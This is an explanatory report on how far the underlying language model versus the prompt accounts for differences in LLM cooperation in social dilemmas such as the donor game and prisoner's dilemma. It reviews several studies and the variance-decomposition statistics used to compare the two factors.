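# Underlying Model versus Prompt as the Source of Differences in Language-Model Cooperation

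## The question, the games and the measures

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. To study how such models would treat one another, researchers often have them play social dilemmas, a type of game used in economics. In these games, each player earns more by not cooperating, but the group earns more if everyone cooperates. The researcher describes the game in words, and the model replies with a move. The cooperation rate is the share of moves, or of the money at stake, that goes to the cooperative option.

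Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can cooperate at very different rates in the same game under the same instructions. Adding a line such as "You are selfish" to the prompt can also greatly change any one model's rate. The question is whether the model or the prompt accounts for more of the variation. This matters in practice to someone who runs a thousand agents on a shared resource, because switching to another company's model and rewriting the instructions take different amounts of work and money. But the question is imprecise, because "model" and "prompt" each cover several things, and the usual statistic for comparing their shares of the variation depends on what the experimenter chose to vary.

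### What the two words cover

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. They then post-train it to follow instructions, usually with example answers first and with rewards or human preferences afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "base model" for the product of pretraining alone, as does *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares cooperation at successive stages of training. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses the phrase for whatever model an agent runs on, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are commercial products that have been through every stage. A reader who assumed the narrower meaning would mistake a comparison of three companies' products for a comparison of three pretraining runs. To avoid this confusion,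 this report uses *underlying model* for the trained model that runs an agent and *pretrained model* for the model before instruction and alignment training.

Swapping one underlying model for another changes the pretraining text, the alignment training and the size together. It often also changes the reasoning mode, meaning whether and for how long the model works through a problem before it answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a case that separates some of these factors. The developers of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, built several versions from a single pretrained model, including a "Think" version for explicit reasoning and an "Instruct" version for conversation. They trained a third version with reinforcement learning (training by reward) without first showing it example answers. If "Think" and "Instruct" cooperated at different rates, the difference would come from the model,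 but pretraining could not explain it. Comparisons between providers rarely allow that kind of inference. A product's name may not even identify one fixed model, because companies update their models without notice.

The prompt also has many parts, since it includes everything the model reads: the rules, the payoff numbers, any story around them, the language they are in, the record of earlier rounds, and any goal or persona. (A persona tells the model what kind of character it is. An attitude, such as "selfish" or "collective", is a disposition that the experimenter attaches to a strategy.) These parts are easy to confuse. For example, the system prompt that Vallinder and Hughes wrote explains who gives and who receives, then tells each player to maximize the units it holds after the final round. That instruction is a goal, and the rules of the game would be complete without it. So a model's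 default, meaning its play with no persona and no attitude, may still be play under an instruction to maximize its own payoff.

Some designs vary parts of the prompt separately. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft, all with the same stages and the same four kinds of action. They ran the same ten personas through all three, so story and persona vary independently. Although these are not cooperation games, the same method can be used to study cooperation. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) lists persona format, instruction framing and how the prompt presents past play as separate things to test.

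In a repeated game, the prompt includes the history of play, which the players' own choices produce. Most experiments use self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model, so changing the model also changes the partners and the history that each copy reads in the next round. A small difference in round one can therefore affect every later prompt. Liu and colleagues deal with this by adding a test in which different versions of a model read identical records of past rounds and only the current choice counts. Without some such control, "same prompt" means little more than the same opening instructions.

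### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses four letters for the payoffs. A lone defector gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. A lone cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

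T > R > P > S.

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player whose partner defects gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who follow that reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. Many versions also require R to be at least half of T + S. With these payoffs, a cooperating pair gets 6 in total and a mixed pair gets 5, so mutual cooperation also gives the highest total.

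The public goods game extends the problem to n players. Each receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by k and splits the result equally, whoever paid in. A player with endowment e who contributes g earns

e − g + (k/n) × (everyone's contributions added together).

The multiplier k must satisfy 1 < k < n. Each token in the pool then produces more than one token for the group, since k is above 1, but the contributor gets back only k/n of a token, which is less than they put in, since k is below n.

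The human experiment in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* has four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are as follows:

| Players who give all 20 | Each giver earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
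| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A giver who stops giving moves one row down and one column to the right, for example from 32 to 44 tokens or from 8 to 20. Whatever the others do, this gains the player 12 tokens and reduces the group's total by 12. If all four players stop giving, each ends with 20 tokens instead of 32.

In the donor game, one player (the donor) gives up some amount x, and another (the recipient) gets 2x. The general form has a cost c and a larger benefit b. In the version that Vallinder and Hughes use, players alternate between the two roles and never meet a past partner again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Reputation can still make giving worthwhile, since donors see something of how the recipient behaved earlier. If everyone gives x on their turn, each player gives x and receives 2x over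 two rounds, a profit of x. A player who keeps everything while the others go on giving makes 2x. If two players gave to each other simultaneously, the possible payoffs would be 2x, x, 0 and −x, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

The meaning of "cooperation rate" depends on the game. A prisoner's dilemma offers two moves, so the rate is how often players choose to cooperate. A public goods or donor game may let players give any amount, so a rate of 50% could mean that every player gave half or that half the players gave everything. Some studies report earnings instead. Vallinder and Hughes use average resources at the end, which is a reasonable sign of cooperation in their game but exaggerates differences in generosity, because players who have received more can give more and a modest gap compounds over the rounds. In other games, giving more doesn't always raise earnings. In the collective-risk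 game, a group earns its benefit once enough players have contributed, so any contribution beyond that threshold is wasted.

### Dividing up the variation

Suppose an experimenter runs two imaginary models, A and B, under a neutral prompt and under a selfish persona, and gets the following cooperation rates.

| | Neutral prompt | Selfish persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
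| Model B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 15% | 40% |

The main effect of a factor is the effect of changing it, averaged over all levels of the other factor. On average, changing the model from B to A raises the rate by 20 points, and changing the prompt from selfish to neutral raises it by 50 points.

These two averages do not quite reproduce the table. The persona costs model A 60 points and model B only 40, so the effect of the prompt depends on the model. That dependence is the interaction. If the two factors simply added up, model A under the neutral prompt would sit at 40 + 10 + 25 = 75%, and its actual rate is 80%. The other three cells miss by 5 points as well. (An interaction also depends on the scale. In proportional terms the persona removes three quarters of A's cooperation and four fifths of B's, which makes B the more sensitive model.)

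A factor's share of variance is its sum of squares (these deviations squared and added over the four cells) divided by the total. The model averages lie 10 points from the overall average of 40, so the model's sum of squares is 4 × 10² = 400. The prompt averages lie 25 points away, which gives 4 × 25² = 2,500. The interaction gives 4 × 5² = 100. These add up to 3,000, which is also the total calculated directly from each cell's distance to 40. The prompt therefore accounts for 83% of the variance, the model for 13% and the interaction for 3%. Real experiments repeat each cell many times because a model's replies vary from run to run, and this variation adds a further part that neither factor explains.

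The prompt seems to have the larger effect here, but that may depend on which prompts and models the experimenter chose. If the experimenter had replaced the selfish persona with a rewording of the neutral prompt, A would have cooperated at 74% and B at 48%. If the second model had been C, it would have cooperated at 50% whatever the persona.

| What the experiment varies | Model's share | Prompt's share | Interaction's share |
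|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, neutral and selfish | 13.3% | 83.3% | 3.3% |
| A and B, neutral and reworded | 97.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| A and C, neutral and selfish | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B, neutral only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model A is the same model in every row. In the A and C row, the model's share is zero even though the two models differ by 30 points under each prompt. A cooperates more under the neutral prompt and C cooperates more under the selfish one, so the differences cancel when averaged. A reader who looked only at the main effects would conclude that the choice of model made no difference.

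The bottom row matters most for reading the evidence. A factor that an experiment does not vary gets a share of zero by construction, so the zero is not evidence that the factor has no effect. All the systematic variation must come from the models if an experiment tests many models with one prompt, and from the prompts if it tests one model with many prompts. When an experiment varies both, the shares still depend on how much the chosen models differ and how much the chosen prompts differ, so any conclusion about which factor dominates applies only to the range of models and prompts tested.

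Geneticists long ago had the same argument about genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, calls the method "a local analysis" because it describes the mix of genotypes and environments in the population at hand, and a different mix can give a different result. Genetic variance may be low either because the genes hardly matter or because everyone in the population carries the same ones, and the statistic doesn't distinguish between the two. Lewontin also warns against reading a factor's share of the variance as the amount of variation that would disappear if that factor stopped varying. For example, if model C is dropped and only model A is run under the two prompts, the variance doubles, because A is the model that reacts to personas. Lewontin instead wants the full table of outcomes for each combination.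 For language models, that means reporting the cooperation rate of every model under every prompt alongside any percentage.

The number of models and prompts matters as well as their spread. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, analyzes simulated scores from three models and four prompts. The estimated variance between models is 0.077, but its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136, which makes the estimate nearly useless for generalizing to other models. Kishore recommends that researchers decide whether they are interested only in the three models tested or are treating them as a sample, in which case three is very few. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, a study of safety benchmarks, limit their claim about the model's share of the variation to the three models they tested. Unequal numbers of models and prompts can also bias a comparison, because a factor with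 ten levels has more chances to pick up variation, including noise, than a factor with three.

Cooperation research has no agreed rule for choosing prompts. Kishore, who studies the scoring of language learners' writing, accepts rewordings that keep the scoring criteria intact and treats one that adds a criterion as a different instrument. By that standard, "You are selfish" is hardly a variant of a neutral prompt. It comes close to telling the model which move to make, so a low cooperation rate after it may show little more than that the model followed instructions. But people who deploy agents do give them goals and characters, so leaving such lines out would shrink the share of the differences attributed to the prompt and wouldn't reflect how agents are used.

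## The donor game played by three models under one prompt

In December 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had models from three companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o) play the same donor game under the same instructions. Their societies differed roughly a hundredfold in wealth. The result drew attention to a difference that the usual benchmarks did not measure, and later rankings of providers cover many more models and games. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, so the scores are of little use for judging the products now on sale. The experiment still matters for its design, which keeps the opening instructions fixed and changes only the model.

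The game is a test of indirect reciprocity, which means helping people who have helped others.

### How the game ran

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. Before play begins, each agent reads a description of the game and writes a one-sentence strategy. In each of the 12 rounds, a donor reads its strategy, both players' current holdings and a short record of past giving, then decides how many units to give up. The recipient gets twice that number, and the two swap roles for the next round.

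If the recipient is A, the record shows the donor what share of its holdings A gave to B in the previous round, what share B gave to C in the round before that, and so on for at most three rounds. The donor can therefore see whether A was stingy towards B and whether B had been stingy too, in which case a fair-minded donor might excuse A.

The rule against repeated pairings can't hold literally. Strictly alternating roles splits the 12 agents into two groups of six, and each agent meets only agents from the other group, so over 12 rounds some pairs must meet again with their roles reversed. But the prompt gives a donor no memory of its own earlier partners beyond the chain, so it has little chance to repay them.

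Agents that receive in the last round tend to finish ahead. To correct for this, Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice in each generation, resetting resources in between, and ranked the agents by their average across the two games. The top six survived and kept their strategies. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into strategies of their own. Each model had five runs of 10 generations.

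### What the societies earned

If every agent gave away all its units, the total would double in each round after the first, and the agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. The total grows far more slowly when agents give less. The averages below are calculated from the rules, assuming that every agent gives the same share in every round.

| Share given in every round | Average final resources |
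|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini 1.5 Flash a few hundred, and GPT-4o so few that its line looked like zero on a shared graph. These rough figures come from *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an early 2025 interview with both researchers on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the published graphs of individual runs, the vertical axis stops at 6,000 for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. The agents in each society use a mix of strategies, so the table converts units to giving rates only loosely, but it suggests steady giving of 70 to 80% for Claude, around half for Gemini and a fifth or less for GPT-4o. Generosity therefore differs perhaps fourfold between the models, and compounding accounts for the rest of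 the gap in units.

Only Claude's average rose over the generations. All five GPT-4o runs declined slightly, and several Gemini runs climbed before cooperation collapsed. The five Claude runs also differed greatly, with three building up cooperation and two failing to. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% of their holdings in the failed runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society slides into mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if early giving were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a one in ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

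The 12 agents in a run read and copy one another, so each run should count as one observation, and each model has only five runs. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o is large enough to show even in so small a sample. More precise estimates, such as how often a Claude society succeeds, would need many more runs.

In a second version, donors could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Claude's average rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. The same extra paragraph in the prompt thus had opposite effects on two models, an interaction between model and prompt.

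Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Each model had 7,200 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, two games per generation, 10 generations and five runs), so Claude agents punished only about four times in total. These few punishments can hardly have enforced cooperation on their own. Either the threat was enough (the prompt warned that others might punish too), or the gain was partly luck, given how much Claude runs vary.

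### How the strategies came apart

The strategies were fairly similar in the first generation. One Claude agent proposed to give 40% at first and then the average of the donations it saw in the chain, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. One GPT-4o agent proposed to start at 20%, then raise its donation by 10% if the recipient had given more than half and lower it by 10% if the recipient had given less.

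By the tenth generation, one Claude strategy was to donate 62% in the first round. In later rounds, the donor took a weighted average of the donations in the chain, with most weight on the recipient's own, and added 19 points, up to a cap of 89%. A recipient who had given less than 24% got a reduced gift, but still at least 25%. If all 12 agents followed this rule, they would give 62% in the first round, 81% in the second, and 89% in the third.

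A GPT-4o strategy from the tenth generation started at 6%. It added 7% if anyone in the chain had given more than half, subtracted 4% if anyone had given less than a quarter, and stayed between 6% and 42%. A society of such agents would stay at 6%, because no donor would ever see anyone in the chain give more than half. Both strategies reward generosity, but agents using the Claude strategy add to whatever donation they observe, while those using the GPT-4o strategy give more only after seeing generosity that none of them would show first.

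Gemini's strategies contained few numbers. They started with a "moderate" donation and later included a "dynamic forgiveness factor", and they changed less over the generations.

Vallinder and Hughes considered three explanations for Claude's rise. The first is that its agents began more generously, though in the best runs they were not far ahead of Gemini's. The second is that they treated free-riders badly enough for generous agents to earn more and survive. In the best Claude run, increasingly generous agents survived in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, but the researchers call the effect weak. The third is that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, while new GPT-4o agents tended to write less generous ones.

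### One competitive instruction

Every agent in every society read that its goal was to maximize its own units and that the best-performing half would survive. The experiment therefore compares how three models respond to a competitive instruction. A model that gives little may be selfish by default, or it may be following the instruction closely. GPT-4o's late strategies, which refer to preserving resources, fit either explanation. A version without the goal would help to separate the two, but the published experiment doesn't include one.

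The variations Vallinder and Hughes published change the rules of the game. With a donation multiplier of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, cooperation still rose with Claude, changed little with Gemini and fell with GPT-4o. When donors saw only one link of the chain, Claude's rise was weaker and Gemini's occasional gains disappeared. The order of the models therefore holds across several payoffs, but the models were always given the same goal, and the researchers acknowledge that other prompting strategies might affect each model differently.

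Vallinder described some unpublished trials to The Cognitive Revolution but warned that they were not systematic. An outright instruction to cooperate worked well. Reminding GPT-4o that others would return cooperation had surprisingly little effect, but giving every agent the same agreeable personality scores raised its cooperation a great deal. None of these prompts made GPT-4o's cooperation grow from one generation to the next. If these results hold up, the prompt can fairly easily set how much agents give, but whether giving grows over generations depends more on the model.

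In single-model populations, an agent's score reflects its partners' generosity as well as its own, so the published gap describes whole societies better than individual agents. In another unpublished trial, Vallinder started with four agents of each model and added two of each in every new generation. The mixed society did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and it declined over time. Vallinder attributes this to the GPT-4o agents profiting from the others' generosity at first, until the others adjusted. A society that is one third Claude may therefore get far less than a third of the Claude societies' wealth.

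The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the companies' approaches to training. One run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Google's model belonged to a far cheaper class of product. Vallinder and Hughes also point out that a game may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's.

### Selection or biased rewriting

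The third explanation for Claude's rise is also an objection to calling the result evolution by selection. If each new agent writes a slightly more generous strategy than those it has read, average giving will climb even if survival doesn't depend on success. Vallinder and Hughes recognized this and said a proper test would place new agents against a fixed background population.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection and controls for it in a different experiment. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and only their system prompts differ. When an agent goes bankrupt, it leaves, and the model creates a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fines wrong answers, and the other charges for each token (a short piece of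 text) an agent produces. Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting is told the payment rules.

The neutral condition has no payments. Two randomly chosen agents leave in each round, and random members of the population supply the prompts for rewriting. Any trend in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
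| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

The 29-point rise in the neutral condition is not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues correct for their 12 tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs, they do not rule out a bias. The measured rise is about half the size of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Without the neutral condition, the whole 57-point rise would have looked like an effect of selection. The token market gives clearer evidence, because accuracy fell there even though the rewriting, if anything, pushed it up.

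The market study doesn't settle the matter for the donor game, because it used one model and involved no cooperation. But it does suggest a control that is missing here, which would choose the six survivors at random, hide the scores, and test whether Claude societies still grow richer. If they did, selection would not be needed to explain the trend.

The difference between the models would remain, since each model did its own rewriting, but it would be a difference in how the models revise advice rather than in how their societies reward generous members. "Bias" is also a slightly unfair word, because new agents in the donor game, unlike the market agents, knew the rules and the goal. A Claude agent that raised its donations may have reasoned that a generous reputation would benefit it.

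### How models judge donors

Reputation supports giving only if observers draw suitable conclusions from what they see. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested that step separately. They gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps or refuses to help another, who already has a good or bad reputation. The scenes varied in names, wording and the kind of help. The models had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad".

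Nearly all the models agreed that helping recipients in good standing is good and refusing them is bad. The only clear exception was Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. The models disagreed about recipients in bad standing, for whom theorists distinguish four norms. To see what each norm would lead to, Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 people who always help, never help, or help only those in good standing, and who tend to copy whoever earns more. Everyone in the population adopts the same verdicts, and the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up.

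| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Resulting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, with newer and larger versions usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients. GPT-4o looked close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused a good recipient, which was enough to reduce simulated cooperation to a low level. Models from the same company could also differ widely, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so the provider is a poor predictor of a model's norm.

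The ranking of models also depends on how reputations spread. The table assumes that everyone shares one opinion of each person. When people form opinions privately, Llama 3.3 70B's norm goes from the best result to almost no cooperation. Someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad looks like a wrongdoer to anyone who considers that person good, and the disagreements multiply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image score, holds up better because its judgment of a donor hardly depends on the recipient's reputation.

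Claude 3.5 Sonnet also seems to have played the donor game by image score. Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that, in preliminary tests, Claude agents withheld money equally from plain defectors and from agents who had refused to give in order to punish a defector. The longer chain may have helped them for another reason, such as showing how generous the society was overall.

Pires and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt for a subset of the models. Telling these models that their verdicts could influence others, and that their goal was to maximize cooperation, moved all of them towards image score. Asking whether the verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal made all of them harsher on people who refused. The effects of two vaguer instructions varied by model. Phi-4 became more lenient when asked to imagine itself in the donor's place, while Llama 3.1 8B became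 stricter. Llama 3.1 8B called the donor bad in every case when asked what would happen if everyone judged as it did, even if the donor had helped a good recipient.

Prompts shifted the norms a lot for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B but only a little for Qwen 2.5 7B, and each model stayed in the same broad region. Giving a model the goal of maximizing cooperation could even reduce cooperation. In the simulation with shared reputations, cooperation would fall from 75% to 51% if a model moved all the way from simple standing to image score.

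### Newer models in similar games

Later studies tested newer models in different games, so their results do not directly update the 2024 scores. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. It compares reputation systems, repeated play, mediators and contracts as ways to increase cooperation, and reports that contracts and mediation are the most effective.

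*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original. Its donors also face changing partners and are told to maximize their own long-term payoff, but they choose only whether to give, and there are no generations. In the basic version, only the two players learn what the donor did. In the other, the recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones. The cooperation rates below are for a game with no fixed end.

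| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip accounts for 90% of the variation in these 16 averages, the model for 6% and the interaction between them for 4%. Gossip reaches a donor as text in its prompt, so by this report's definitions the prompt matters far more than the model here. But gossip changes the incentives as well as the wording, because a donor can gain from giving only when there is gossip and players care enough about future rounds. The agents also write the gossip themselves, so part of the prompt comes from the model.

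The models differed again when the game had a known last round. Giving in that round earns nothing afterwards, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even with gossip available, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, while some chat models gave at high rates. Zhu and colleagues criticize the 2024 donor game because it also had a fixed length, and purely self-interested players should never give in such a game. But the agents in that game did not know how many rounds remained, so they could not reason back from the last round.

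## Many models given the same prompt

The donor game ranked three models, while Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave the same prompts to 25 models from seven companies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic's larger models stand apart, but among OpenAI's and Google's models the exact version matters far more than the company. The published rates therefore don't fully support Affonso's claim that the provider is the dominant predictor of cooperation. Because every model received the same prompts, the experiment cannot show whether the model matters more than the prompt.

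### A 70-point spread

Each model played 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games and three related problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill equally when everyone is free to order the expensive dish. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt described the rules and payoffs in sentences, gave the number of rounds, listed all earlier moves and had the model choose between two letters, such as J and F. The published example prompt has no persona and no instruction to earn as much as possible, so these cooperation rates are probably closer to the models' defaults than the donor-game results are.

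Affonso also shuffled the letters and the order of the options, a sensible precaution. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and found that swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

The 25 models differed much more in how often they cooperated than in how they played other kinds of game. For cooperation, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.52, calculated from the 25 published rates. It was 0.06 for coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices, and 0.11 for strategic depth, which is roughly how many steps ahead a player reasons about other players. The cooperation rates average 39%, close to the 37% that Affonso cites for people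 in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

Affonso describes the spread in cooperation as 48-fold, which is Opus's rate of 71.5% divided by GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%. The ratio is that large mainly because Nano's rate is almost zero. If Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have halved to 24, while the difference would have shrunk only from 70 points to 68.5. The ratio is also imprecise, because Nano's 95% interval of 1.0% to 1.9% allows anything from 38-fold to 72-fold even if Opus's rate is exactly right. If one counts defections instead, the two models differ by a factor of 3.5 (98.5% against 28.5%), although the gap is still 70 points.

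### How much the company's name predicts

| Company | Models tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking mode) | 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 60% |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 35% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) | 53.7% (GPT-4.1) | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% (DeepSeek V3) | 36.6% (DeepSeek R1) | 34% |
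| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% (Qwen 3.5 Flash) | – | – |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% (Ministral 14B) | – | – |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% (LLaMA 3.3 70B) | – | – |

OpenAI's models differ from one another by up to 52 points and Google's by up to 48, so a buyer can predict little about how a model will behave from the company's name alone.

Affonso writes that the company behind a model explains more of the variance in cooperation than model size, reasoning ability or generation. The paper supports this with each company's average and range, but no analysis of variance. In an analysis of the 25 published rates, counting each model once, the company accounts for 40% of the variance. But assigning seven company labels to the 25 models at random would account for 25% on average, since the average for a company with one model is always that model's own rate. Dividing the models into two groups, nine frontier models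 (the companies' most capable) and 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for 36%, nearly as much as dividing them into seven companies.

The provider is a better predictor when the comparison is limited to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have at least six models each. It then accounts for 36% of the variance, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Most of this comes from the difference between Anthropic and the other two companies. When only Google and OpenAI are compared, the provider accounts for 2%.

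Affonso's analysis of the models' written reasoning points to the same conclusion. Word choice differs 1.33 times as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. When Anthropic's models are excluded, the ratio is 1.0, so sharing a developer makes no difference among the rest.

Smaller comparisons often can't separate the effect of the company from that of the version. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, had four Chinese companies' models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then simulated populations of agents using them. Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of the populations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the Chinese and Western averages were both 5.0%. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's disposition depends on its laboratory. The country evidently doesn't explain the differences, but with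 only one model per laboratory, differences between versions could explain them just as well. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that outcomes differ more between providers than between generations, and that Claude 4.6 behaves almost exactly like its predecessor. But it covers only four newer models from three providers, and Affonso's larger sample contains big changes within both Google and OpenAI.

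Affonso's claim, at best, ranks the provider against other facts about the model, not against the prompt. Affonso planned to include cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts in the study, but did not run these at scale.

### Different opponents for large and small models

The 16 cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and a set of programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They played five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models cost 10 to 30 times as much to run, so they played only the programmed strategies, once per combination.

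Anthropic's four frontier models each cooperated about 70% of the time, and its two cheaper Haiku models about 40%. Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with capability, but the models' opponents also behaved differently. Opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds before a choice by Claude Opus 4.6, and in only 50% of those before a choice by Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models nearly always defect after an opponent defects, so more cooperative opponents would have raised either model's cooperation rate.

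Affonso also published how often each model cooperates after each kind of move by its opponent. Those figures let one estimate how often a model would cooperate if its opponents cooperated half the time.

| Model | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | Opponents' actual cooperation | Published rate | Estimate with opponents at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 72% | 72% | 49% |
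| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 18% | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0% | 62% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 5% | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 2% |

The gap between Opus and Haiku falls from 32 points to 12. If Haiku had met opponents as cooperative as Opus's, the estimated gap would be 17 points. This correction is probably too large, because a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates only if the model has just cooperated, so Opus's own cooperation caused some of its opponents' cooperation. But the opponents could plausibly account for half of the difference between the two tiers. Comparing the models only against the programmed strategies, which Haiku also faced, would be fairer than comparing their pooled rates. The gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano is still about 47 points.

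Having only one trial per combination is a smaller problem, because Opus's rate is still based on 72 games and its 95% interval, 64% to 79%, is far from Haiku's.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same scripted opponents. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 prisoner's dilemmas of 20 rounds. The opponent followed either a generous script or an extortionate one, in which it cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating. Before play, the model read that the opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it saw a picture of the opponent's face with an expression that was neutral or suggested cooperative or competitive intentions.

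The models' averages ran from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. De Melo and colleagues report partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with that factor's variation plus the unexplained remainder. It was 0.555 for the opponent's script, 0.184 for reputation, 0.046 for the model and 0.036 for the facial expression. These figures are not shares of one total and do not add up to 1. Converted to sums of squares, the script accounts for 26 times as much variation as the model and the line about reputation for nearly five times as much. (The "model" factor also includes a group of human players as a fourth level.)

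Past moves and reputation are both part of the prompt, so the prompt clearly had a larger effect than the model in this experiment. But the comparison favours the prompt, because the two scripts were designed to be near-opposites while the three models happened to be fairly similar. The models also used the same information differently. Reputation had an effect of 0.660 in GPT-4o's games, four times its effect in Claude 3.5's.

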